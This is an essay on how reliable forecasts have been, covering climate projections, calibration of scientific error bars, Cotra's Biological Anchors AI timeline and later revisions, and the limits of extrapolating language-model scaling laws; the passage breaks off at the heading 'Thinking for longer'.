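In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 early projections with the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. They searched the literature for projections that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide concentrations behind them, and added those from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included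 zero. Ten projections were consistent, four had too much warming and three had too little.

A climate projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate these two causes, the researchers divided each projection's warming by its forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

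The best-known miss is Scenario B, a 1988 warming projection that James Hansen and colleagues described as perhaps the most plausible of their three. It overestimated subsequent warming by about 54%, largely because they expected too much methane and too many halocarbons (industrial gases such as refrigerants). The model's warming per unit of forcing agreed with observations, so most of the error came from its inputs.

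That correction is right for testing the physics, but a reader in 1988 who wanted to know the temperature in 2017 needed the emissions forecast to be right as well. For that reader, the relevant score is ten out of 17, though it slightly understates the projections' accuracy. Three of the 17 are scenarios from the same Hansen paper, and two of those were meant as extremes. Without those two, the score is ten out of 15.

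Some of the successes were partly luck, because errors offset each other. Several climate models from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing at once. This ignored the heat that oceans slowly absorb and made the projected warming too high, while leaving out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide made it too low. One projection from 1970 scores 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. Modelers could have checked for both omissions, but comparing final temperatures alone would not have revealed them.

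### How often error bars miss

Researchers cannot estimate a failure rate from four cases, so they look at coverage, the share of stated intervals that turn out to contain the true value. Scientists usually state uncertainty as a standard deviation. If errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, the true value lies within one standard deviation of the estimate 68% of the time, within two 95% of the time and within 2.3 about 98% of the time.

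Henrion and Fischhoff, in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986, reprinted 2002), tested the error bars on quantities such as the speed of light by comparing old measurements with newer, more precise values. About 2% of the new values should have fallen outside the old 98% intervals. A review of expert judgement for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists six of their data sets. The share outside ranged from none in a set of 7 to 29% in a set of 17, and was 7% in the largest set, of 306. Pooling the six gives about 40 misses in 402, or 10%. Hammitt and Shlyakhter, in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (1999), summarise the study's range as 10 to 40%, which fits most of the smaller sets but not the largest.

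Errors were also correlated between laboratories. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) recounts that published values for the speed of light dipped in the 1930s and 1940s, and that some physicists wondered whether light was slowing down. In particle physics, six measurements of one quantity before 1973 agreed reasonably well with each other, but later, more accurate measurements differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations. Henrion and Fischhoff report that the discrepancy remained unexplained. Kelvin's estimates of the ages of the Earth and the Sun had also agreed with each other.

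#### Measurements and projections compared

Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, extended the method from measurements to forecasts. For measurements he used several hundred quantities in nuclear and particle physics, and kept only cases where the new value was much more precise than the old. For forecasts he used the United Nations' 1972 projections of the 1985 populations of 133 countries, and the US government's projections of 1990 energy use, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987 for about 180 sectors each time.

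He divided each error by the stated standard deviation to get a normalised error *x*, and described the results with a simple model of overconfidence. Let *t* be the true standard deviation divided by the stated one. If *t* varies from one estimate to the next with distribution *f*(*t*), the distribution of *x* is a mixture of bell curves of different widths:

$$p(x) = \int_1^\infty f(t)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,t}\,e^{-x^2/2t^2}\,dt$$

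Shlyakhter assumed that *f*(*t*), the distribution of the ratio of true to stated uncertainty, is the right-hand half of a bell curve that starts at *t* = 1 and has spread *u*. When *u* is zero, every stated uncertainty is correct. He found that *u* was about 1 for physical measurements and about 3 for population and energy projections, so true uncertainties averaged about 1.8 and 3.4 times the stated ones. Hammitt and Shlyakhter calculate that, with these values of *u*, the chance of an error beyond two stated standard deviations is about 25% for measurements and almost 50% for projections, compared with 5% for a normal distribution.

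Forecasters did not become better calibrated as the target date approached. The 1987 energy projections were somewhat more accurate than those of 1983, but their ranges were narrower, so about the same proportion of them missed.

The figure for projections is less solid than the one for measurements. The energy forecasters gave low, middle and high cases without attaching probabilities to them, and Shlyakhter assumed that the range from low to high was meant to contain the outcome with 68% probability. If they meant it only to show what happens under different growth rates, the 50% miss rate makes them look more confident than they were. But he also dropped 47 of the 182 sectors in the 1983 projections, where the error was more than a hundred times the stated uncertainty, because he reasoned that doubt about the model's parameters could not have caused errors that large. An estimate of structural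 error should include those sectors, and counting them as misses would raise the rate for that year from about 50% to about 63%.

#### Heavy tails

The largest of these studies needs no true values at all. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each with at least five independent measurements, from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by the combined uncertainty:

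$$z = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2}}$$

where *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the two values and *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> their stated standard uncertainties. The table gives the share of pairs that disagreed by more than each multiple.

| Field | *z* > 1 | *z* > 2 | *z* > 3 | *z* > 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 35% | 23% | 12% |
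| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 47% | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Fundamental constants | 42% | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Expected from a normal distribution | 32% | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

In the first column, most fields are fairly close to the normal distribution. Scientists judge the typical size of their errors fairly well. But large errors are much more common than a normal distribution implies, a pattern statisticians call heavy tails. In Bailey's nuclear data, the share of disagreements falls only from 3.3% at five standard uncertainties to 0.9% at ten. Under a normal distribution, it would fall by a factor of more than 10<sup>16</sup>.

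Heavy tails limit how much a forecaster gains by widening a bell curve. Doubling every error bar in the nuclear data would bring the share of disagreements beyond two standard uncertainties back to about 5%. But 0.9% would still lie beyond five of the doubled uncertainties, about 15,000 times the share expected under a bell curve.

Bailey rejects several ordinary explanations for the heavy tails. Underestimating every uncertainty by the same factor would produce a wider bell curve, which would still have thin tails. Selective publication could not produce heavy tails either, because scientists would have to discard millions of studies to get one false result at five standard deviations by chance. Old, careless work is not the reason, since the laboratory comparisons have the heaviest tails and 93% of them were less than 16 years old. The participants also did not know what answer to expect.

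All three causes of failure appear among errors that someone later traced. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was off by three standard deviations because he used a wrong number for the viscosity of air. In 1996 a German national laboratory published a value for the gravitational constant that was 50 standard deviations from the accepted one. Its staff took eight years to trace the error to a plausible but mistaken assumption about part of their apparatus. Physicists at the LEP particle collider near Geneva did not know for several years that current leaking from local railway lines was altering the accelerator's magnetic field, and therefore their measurements of a particle's mass, because nobody had considered trains as a possible source of error.

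Bailey attributes the heavy tails to the way researchers find hidden errors. They check whether results agree under different conditions, but can make only a few independent checks, so they usually catch large errors but miss a few. More checking helps. When six leading national laboratories compared physical standards such as mass and length, their results had much lighter tails, although their chemical measurements did not.

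### Does this apply to AI forecasts?

The four cases are weak evidence of how often estimates fail. The United States has carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, and those that yielded roughly what their designers expected are little known. A writer can also choose cases to suit a conclusion, citing failures like Castle Bravo to argue that AI forecasters are overconfident or successes like Neptune to defend them. The studies of whole data sets avoid most of this problem, because Bailey took his measurements from standard compilations whether or not they had turned out well, and Hausfather and colleagues chose projections by fixed criteria. Some selection remains, since Shlyakhter left out extreme errors. Bailey's figures may understate the true error because, as he points out, measurements that share a method can all agree and all be wrong.

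Forecasts of AI progress are more like energy projections than laboratory measurements, because they depend on investment, regulation and inventions that have not happened yet. A laboratory measures something that exists now and can repeat the measurement. Energy projections missed about twice as often as measurements did.

But all of these rates measure errors relative to the stated uncertainty, so they depend on how confident forecasters in each field were. If a forecaster's 95% interval for some AI capability runs from 2028 to 2060, the standard deviation is about eight years. An error of five standard deviations on the early side would put the date in 2004, which has already passed. Forecasters who give intervals this wide should expect to miss less often than physicists who quote six digits, although nothing similar limits how late the date could be.

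The failure rate depends a good deal on which forecasts one chooses for comparison. Weather forecasters in Chicago made 17,514 forecasts of the chance of rain, and the NRC review describes their calibration as nearly perfect. They forecast every day and soon learn whether they were right. People who forecast the arrival of advanced AI have little such practice, so the weather record is a poor guide to theirs. Excluding weather, the share of estimates that missed by more than two standard deviations was 16% in nuclear and particle physics, 35% in the laboratory comparisons, and almost 50% in energy and population projections. The climate projections failed a somewhat different test five times in 15.

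In calculated forecasts without a record of quick feedback, nominal 95% intervals have historically missed the outcome between about one time in six and one time in two. One in three is a reasonable starting guess for AI, though no study has measured the rate directly. That guess is higher than the rate for laboratory measurements because AI progress depends on human decisions, and lower than the rate for energy projections because those ranges were never explicit probabilities. The evidence for heavy tails is stronger, since they appear in every field Bailey examined, so forecasters have reason not to rely on a normal distribution for extreme outcomes.

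These figures include every miss, even those that came from a wrong number, so in one respect they overstate the probability that a model has left something out. In another they understate it, because they count the climate models of the 1970s as successes even though those models ignored both the oceans' uptake of heat and most of the greenhouse gases.

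## Why does the Biological Anchors forecast now look too late?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report is known as Biological Anchors because it estimates the compute required by comparison with brains and evolution. Its median date was about 2052. Most forecasts are now earlier, mainly because effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's inputs implied about 3.6-fold. Transformative AI had not arrived by December 2026, so we can measure the error in the growth rate but not yet the error in the date.

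### Six guesses at the compute required

Cotra started from an earlier Open Philanthropy report's estimate that the human brain's computation is the equivalent of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP a second, with 10<sup>15</sup> as a central figure. According to Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Cotra then multiplied this estimate by ten because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's.

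That is the cost of running the model, and training it costs far more. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculated the training compute *C* as

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here *F* is the compute the model uses per second of its own experience, about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. *P* is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, which Cotra put at around 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>. *KP*<sup>α</sup> is a scaling law for how many units of experience a model of that size needs. *H*, the effective horizon, is the length of each unit in seconds, or how long it takes to find out whether a change made the model better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for running a company.

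Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought any value from one second to several years was plausible. Her median requirement therefore ranges from 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP. Even the low end corresponds to 10<sup>15</sup> seconds of experience, or about 30 million years.

She split this range into three anchors, for short, medium and long horizons, and added three more that use biology differently. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does while growing up, which Epoch AI describes as the years from birth to 32. About 10<sup>9</sup> seconds at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second gives 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, only about ten times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Cotra's median for this anchor was much higher. The evolution anchor counts the computation in every animal brain since the first neurons. Multiplying 10<sup>16</sup> seconds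 by 10<sup>20</sup> animals and 10<sup>5</sup> FLOP a second for each animal gives 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. This treats all animals as nematode worms, because the others hardly affect the total. The genome anchor keeps the training formula but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup>.

The table gives Cotra's weight for each anchor, the median requirement with 2020 algorithms, and two assumptions about how better algorithms would reduce it.

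| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement (FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Most that algorithms can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10<sup>28</sup> | 3.5 years | 100× |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10<sup>31</sup> | 3 years | 100× |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 3 years | 1,000× |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 2 years | 1,000× |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10<sup>38</sup> | 2 years | 10,000× |
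| Evolution | 10% | 10<sup>41</sup> | 2 years | 100,000× |

The weights on the six anchors add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six are far too low. This was a catch-all weight, a probability reserved in case the model's structure was wrong, but it could only make the forecast later.

The assumed horizon length changes the compute requirement by seven orders of magnitude. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, later work from Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that forecasters cannot use horizon length in practice, because it is hard to measure and because developers can save compute by training a model on easier tasks first.

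### From compute to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so a training run of 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed that the price would halve every 2.5 years, somewhat faster than it had been falling. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. In her model, transformative AI becomes affordable when this budget can buy the required compute, which shrinks over time.

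In a simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, a dollar buys about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP by 2044. Spending has reached its limit by then, which is about $430 billion if the American economy grows by 3% a year. That buys 3.3 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. Better algorithms have also cut the requirement by their full factor of a thousand, from 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, so the budget is just enough.

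Cotra did this for every anchor, with a wide probability distribution around each requirement, and took a weighted average of the results. In Alexander's summary, the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls similar results, with about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040.

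The forecast looked robust when Alexander tested it in 2022, partly because some of the changes he made push the date in opposite directions. He changed several inputs at once, using different weights, a tenth of the maximum spending, slower economic growth, slower hardware progress and faster algorithmic progress, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. His faster algorithmic rate halved the compute needed every 1.5 years, about half the speed of later estimates.

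Cotra also let the requirement vary over many orders of magnitude but used single numbers for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. The formula for years to wait therefore had a distribution for *R* but almost no uncertainty in *g*. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety at Apollo Research, pointed this out two years after the report and concluded that the model was overconfident.

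### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra's model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. Tom Davidson modeled this possibility in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. In his model, AI systems can do more tasks as effective compute grows. They help design better chips and algorithms and enlarge the economy that pays for training runs, so effective compute grows faster and AI systems take over still more tasks.

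Davidson mainly asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. His best guess was that this would need 10,000 times more effective compute, though he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible. In his model, this takes about 12 years with human effort alone and about five with AI's help.

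Davidson's median date for AI that can do essentially all cognitive work was 2043, while Cotra's framework gives 2053 with the same distribution for the compute required. The feedback loop explains only part of the ten-year difference. Davidson also allowed for more spending on the largest training run, and assumed developers could make up for weaker models by running them with enormous amounts of compute.

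One forecaster left out this known mechanism, and the next included it. It does not explain why effective compute grew so much faster in the first few years, when AI systems still did little of the research, than either forecaster expected. Alexander judged in February 2026 that the feedback had barely begun to have an effect.

### What the growth rate turned out to be

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against data from Epoch AI. Alexander uses the results to assess Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He finds that both forecasters expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, the actual rate compounds to 140,000-fold growth, compared with 600-fold at the forecast rate.

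The expected 3.6 was the product of about 2.8 for compute and 1.3 for algorithms. The measured 10.7 is the product of about 3.6 for compute and 3.0 for algorithms. The two 3.6s are unrelated. On a log scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the expected and measured figures. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of compute. They did not account for developers running their largest training jobs for longer, which probably explains much of the rest.

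Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to human-level AI, as the model sees it, at about twelve orders of magnitude. At constant growth, the wait is

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 22 \text{ years} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.7} \approx 12 \text{ years}$$

Counted from 2020, these periods end in 2042 and 2032. The first date is still a decade before Cotra's median, because the growth she forecasts slows once spending and algorithms reach their limits.

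The faster growth may also slow down. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that when funding for training stops rising, compute will grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. If that happens in 2028, just under four of the twelve orders of magnitude will remain. Covering them would take another six years, until 2034, if algorithms kept improving threefold a year. If algorithmic progress stopped as well, it would take 26 years, until about 2054, which is very close to Cotra's original median.

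#### One study of image classifiers

Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, on ImageNet, a standard test in which a program has to identify what a photograph shows. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved every 16 months.

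Cotra then adjusted this to a halving about every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can improve quickly on a narrow test they optimise directly, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on transformative AI. She also wrote that she had done "very little research" on the question and spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

Measured in logarithms, relying on the original study caused about 70% of the error in the algorithmic rate, and the adjustment caused the other 30%. Even without the adjustment, the study's halving every 16 months is a factor of 1.7 a year, far below 3.0. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy target, where researchers had already made most of the easy improvements, and that progress is much faster on hard targets.

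Alexander applies the same criticism to Davidson, but it fits less well. Davidson wrote that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. In his simple calculation, effective compute grows fivefold a year at first and 2.5-fold a year later, so 3.6-fold is at best an average.

#### The ceilings

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would not have fixed Cotra's model. In the simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, algorithms that improve threefold a year reach the thousandfold ceiling in 2026 instead of 2040, but the forecast date stays at 2044 because the budget does not reach 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP until then. Removing the ceiling moves the date only to 2042 at the old rate, but to 2032 at the faster one.

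For the short-horizon anchor, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would reduce the compute needed by at most a hundredfold by 2100. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, they reached that ceiling by 2024. This makes her ceilings look much too low, though it does not strictly refute them, because the measurements come from today's language models and the ceilings applied to a future system that nobody has built. Alexander thinks that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current ones, but this is true only if the correction also raises the ceilings.

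#### The rerun that gives 2030

Alexander reports that Davidson's model, with Epoch AI's numbers, now gives a date of 2030. Updating the growth rates alone moved the model's best guess from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute required from 10<sup>36</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, arguing that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research. The two changes together gave late 2028, and the 2030 date is roughly the average of Crox's optimistic, central and pessimistic scenarios.

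The growth rates are estimated from data, but the 2.5% is a judgement that Crox acknowledged was hard to ground in evidence. About half of the move from 2040 to 2030 therefore comes from a new guess about the requirement, the quantity that Cotra had been most uncertain about. In the fastest of Crox's scenarios, AI automates all tasks by the end of 2026, which is not going to happen.

The threefold rate for algorithms is also uncertain. An Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of tenfold, which would make total growth 36-fold a year, enough to cross twelve orders of magnitude by late 2027. At 1.1-fold, the bottom of the essay's range, it would take until 2040. The check shows fairly convincingly that 1.3-fold was too low for recent language models, but it does not establish the right number.

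### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field of AI safety, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that better inputs could not fix this kind of forecast, because the brain's use of compute is no guide to how much compute an AI will need. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. They probably use computation in different ways too. In his view, people find the comparison of compute more convincing only because they understand less about it.

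Yudkowsky's example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used the same approach in 1988. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec was right about the growth of computing power but wrong to predict human-level AI for 2010. The example is weaker than it looks, because readers of the essay checked Moravec's book and found that 2010 was his date for a $10 million supercomputer with the power of a brain. He expected machines to equal humans in about 40 years, or around 2028.

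Yudkowsky's second argument was about new methods. If human-level AI came as late as 2040, he expected developers to build it by a route that nobody in 2021 knew, and the numbers in Cotra's model would then describe a machine that no one was building. A new method could in principle need more compute, but he thought it would probably need less, so he expected AI before 2050. (Whether ignorance about methods should make a forecast earlier or later is a question in its own right.)

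Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the report did not assume today's methods would be the ones to succeed. It estimates when one expensive route becomes affordable. By then somebody may well have taken that route or found a cheaper one, so the date is a soft upper limit. On the comparison with energy, he said he would gladly use watts if AI performance improved steadily with power use and if AI had begun to match insects at about an insect's power consumption. That pattern roughly holds for compute but not for watts. He also thought it was wrong to be confident that a new approach would take over by 2040, because deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade.

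The soft upper limit defends the method well, but the median less well. Cotra thought that leaving out routes that need less compute made her dates too late, but that leaving out other obstacles, such as a lack of suitable data, made them too early. She treated the result as a central estimate, and so did most readers. The limit also depends on the compute-heavy route working at all, which Yudkowsky doubted. He expected networks like GPT-3 to stop improving not far above GPT-3's level, however much compute developers gave them.

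That expectation has held up badly. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander concludes that as of early 2026 no new paradigm had replaced deep learning and the scaling laws had mostly held. He sees one break, in 2024, when developers began to use much more test-time compute, the computation a model does while it answers. The length of tasks that AI systems could complete then started to grow faster. Alexander considers this too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind, or to matter much across twelve orders of magnitude.

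So far, the method has done better than Yudkowsky expected, though the date has done worse than Karnofsky expected. But Yudkowsky's claim about unknown routes applied only if AI arrived late. He allowed that if AI came by 2025 or so, researchers might already know how to build it, and said that Cotra's model would be wrong in that case too. Six years of progress with familiar methods is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if those methods stalled and AI came in 2045.

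### Is algorithmic progress one parameter?

Cotra's model could absorb any new idea as algorithmic progress. This makes the model hard to refute, and it raises the question of whether algorithmic progress is a single thing with a single rate.

Chess suggests that the amount of compute saved by better software depends on the standard of play. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one. Modern software could have won that tournament with about 50 times less compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a thousandfold, so by this measure hardware mattered more. But 1995 software could not reach the standard of 2015 with any realistic amount of compute, and by that measure software mattered far more.

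Yudkowsky had made a similar point about AI in general. Cotra's rate implied that methods had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, researchers with 2006 methods and 50 times the compute should have been able to match any AI system of 2021, but he thought they obviously could not. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that each method has a range of compute within which adding more helps, and that new methods mainly extend the range. This would explain why progress looks smooth overall. But Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, replied that today's neural networks might then reach the end of their range, and that their successors might not need the amount of compute that the anchors predict.

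Recent estimates for language models agree with each other better than this would suggest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists halving times of eight months from Epoch AI, six from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and seven and a half from Gundlach and colleagues. But "algorithmic progress" also covers quantities that behave differently. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the compute needed to reproduce an ability falls sixtyfold a year once somebody has achieved it. Most of that estimate's weaknesses would have to be very large to bring it down to threefold a year.

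Several processes can make a later model better than an earlier one with the same training compute. Researchers find designs that learn more from each operation, collect or generate better training data, and find a more efficient balance between model size and the amount of data. Some of these gains grow with scale, as the transformer's did in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. A single yearly factor averages over all these gains, and the average holds only while their mix stays the same.

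Cotra's 1.3 was too low because it assumed that image classifiers could stand in for the most advanced AI. That assumption could be checked after a few years, and Hobbhahn had already guessed in 2022 that the true rate was higher. Replacing 1.3 with 3.0 corrects the forecast for 2020 to 2025. Whether 3.0 will hold in the 2030s depends on the separate processes behind it. Gains from better data could run out, gains that depend on scale will slow when training runs stop growing, and gains from research could speed up if AI systems do more of it.

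## When do AI scaling laws stop predicting?

Scaling laws predict one quantity well, a model's average error on text, when developers train a larger model on more text in much the same way. The predictions fail when the experiments used to fit them were biased, when the curve bends beyond the range those experiments covered, or when developers run short of an input such as data. Progress can also come from something outside the formula, as it did in 2024, when developers began to improve models by having them generate longer reasoning before answering.

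### The formula and an extrapolation

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at Google DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). For each token, the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict language perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from its limited training text. *A*, *B*, α and β are fitted constants. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP.

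Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered most of the data from a published graph and fitted the constants again. They got *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is

$$L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739$$

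A hundred times more compute is enough to train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text. The table shows this scaling extrapolated with the new constants and with the original ones.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Loss, new constants | Loss, original constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.974 | 1.921 |
| 100× | 1.886 | 1.806 |
| 10,000× | 1.848 | 1.750 |
| Unlimited | 1.817 | 1.693 |

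With the original constants, the formula predicts that a hundredfold increase in compute will take the loss below 1.817, which is impossible at any scale with the new constants. The two fits use the same formula and largely the same training runs, so the discrepancy is purely an error in estimating the constants. The original fitting program stopped too early and produced a confidence interval only 0.001 wide for one exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that justifying such a narrow interval would have taken about 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

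### From loss to ability

A loss of 1.974 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% on average (a geometric mean). At a loss of 1.886, the average is 15%. A forecaster can't tell from either number whether the model can repair a computer program, or what anyone would pay for it.

A model's loss only loosely predicts its performance on particular tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. On other tasks, performance can jump suddenly, get worse, or get worse and then recover. The paper also cites a more encouraging result, that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they trained on the same kind of data. A forecaster could then measure the relationship between loss and ability once and reuse it, but only until developers change the data,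 which they do constantly.

### The Kaplan correction

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the scaling laws that made the subject famous. They advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times more text. Developers largely followed this advice. Hoffmann and colleagues list five large models from the next two years. Four of these ranged from 175 to 530 billion parameters, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

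Hoffmann and colleagues found that when training compute grows tenfold, model size and the amount of training text should each grow about 3.2 times. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and was trained on more than four times as much text, using about the same compute. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher.

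Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the error to Kaplan's team leaving the embedding, the table that turns each token into numbers, out of their parameter counts. This hardly matters in a model with billions of parameters, but in one with 10 million other parameters the embedding is half the total, and many of Kaplan's models were small. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training runs at Kaplan's model sizes, and left out the embedding when counting parameters. The best model size then appeared to grow as compute to the power 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the constants, close to Kaplan's 0.73 and well above Chinchilla's 0.50. The true relationship at those sizes is a curve on a logarithmic graph, but over a limited range it is close enough to a straight line to be mistaken for a power law.

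Other researchers emphasize other choices. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), which confirms the Chinchilla advice, describes work that identifies three causes: the omitted computation in the model's last layer, the way training started up, and poor tuning of small models. Lourie and colleagues find that tuning matters by far the most for getting a usable law at all. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each model size, no reliable law appeared. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. All these explanations involve distortions that are large in small models and fade in big ones, which makes them especially harmful when extrapolating from small models to big ones.

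Kaplan's relation between loss and compute also had no floor *E*. Taken literally, it implies that 10,000 times more compute would cut the loss by 41%, compared with 6% in the table above.

Kaplan's wrong assumption could be checked, and within two years someone had done so by training larger models and varying the amount of text. A fit's error bars can still leave out similar biases. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs that all had the same ratio of text to parameters, then used them to predict runs with other ratios. For the Chinchilla formula, the fit implied a standard deviation of 0.048, but the typical error was 0.242, five times as large.

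### Curves that bend

A single power law is a straight line on a logarithmic graph once the floor is subtracted. Zhao and Ren (2026) argue in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* that real curves bend gradually because a model learns many things at different speeds. If it learns web text quickly and mathematics slowly, most of the improvement comes from web text in small runs and from mathematics in large ones, so the slope changes even though each part follows its own power law. Their correction lowers the growth exponent for model size estimated from small Chinchilla runs from 0.67 to between 0.53 and 0.56.

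Sharper changes are harder to anticipate. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws together. With one break it is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

where *y* is the error and *x* is whatever developers are scaling up. The slope is *c*<sub>0</sub> before the break and *c*<sub>0</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub> after it. The break comes at *x* = *d*, and a smaller *f* makes it sharper. This formula extrapolated better than four simpler ones on 69% of the image tasks they tried and 75% of the language tasks.

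It still needs data from beyond the break. When Caballero and colleagues trained models to add four-digit numbers, performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only after including runs with at least 720. The formula shows why. Take *f* = 0.1 and *c*<sub>1</sub> = 2 as an illustration. At half the scale of the break, the term in brackets changes the error by 0.02%, which would vanish in the ordinary variation between runs. At ten times the scale of the break, it cuts the error a hundredfold. A forecaster with data only from below a sharp break can know that breaks happen but has almost no evidence of this one. (Counting past breaks to estimate how often they come is a separate method.)

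### Thinking for longer

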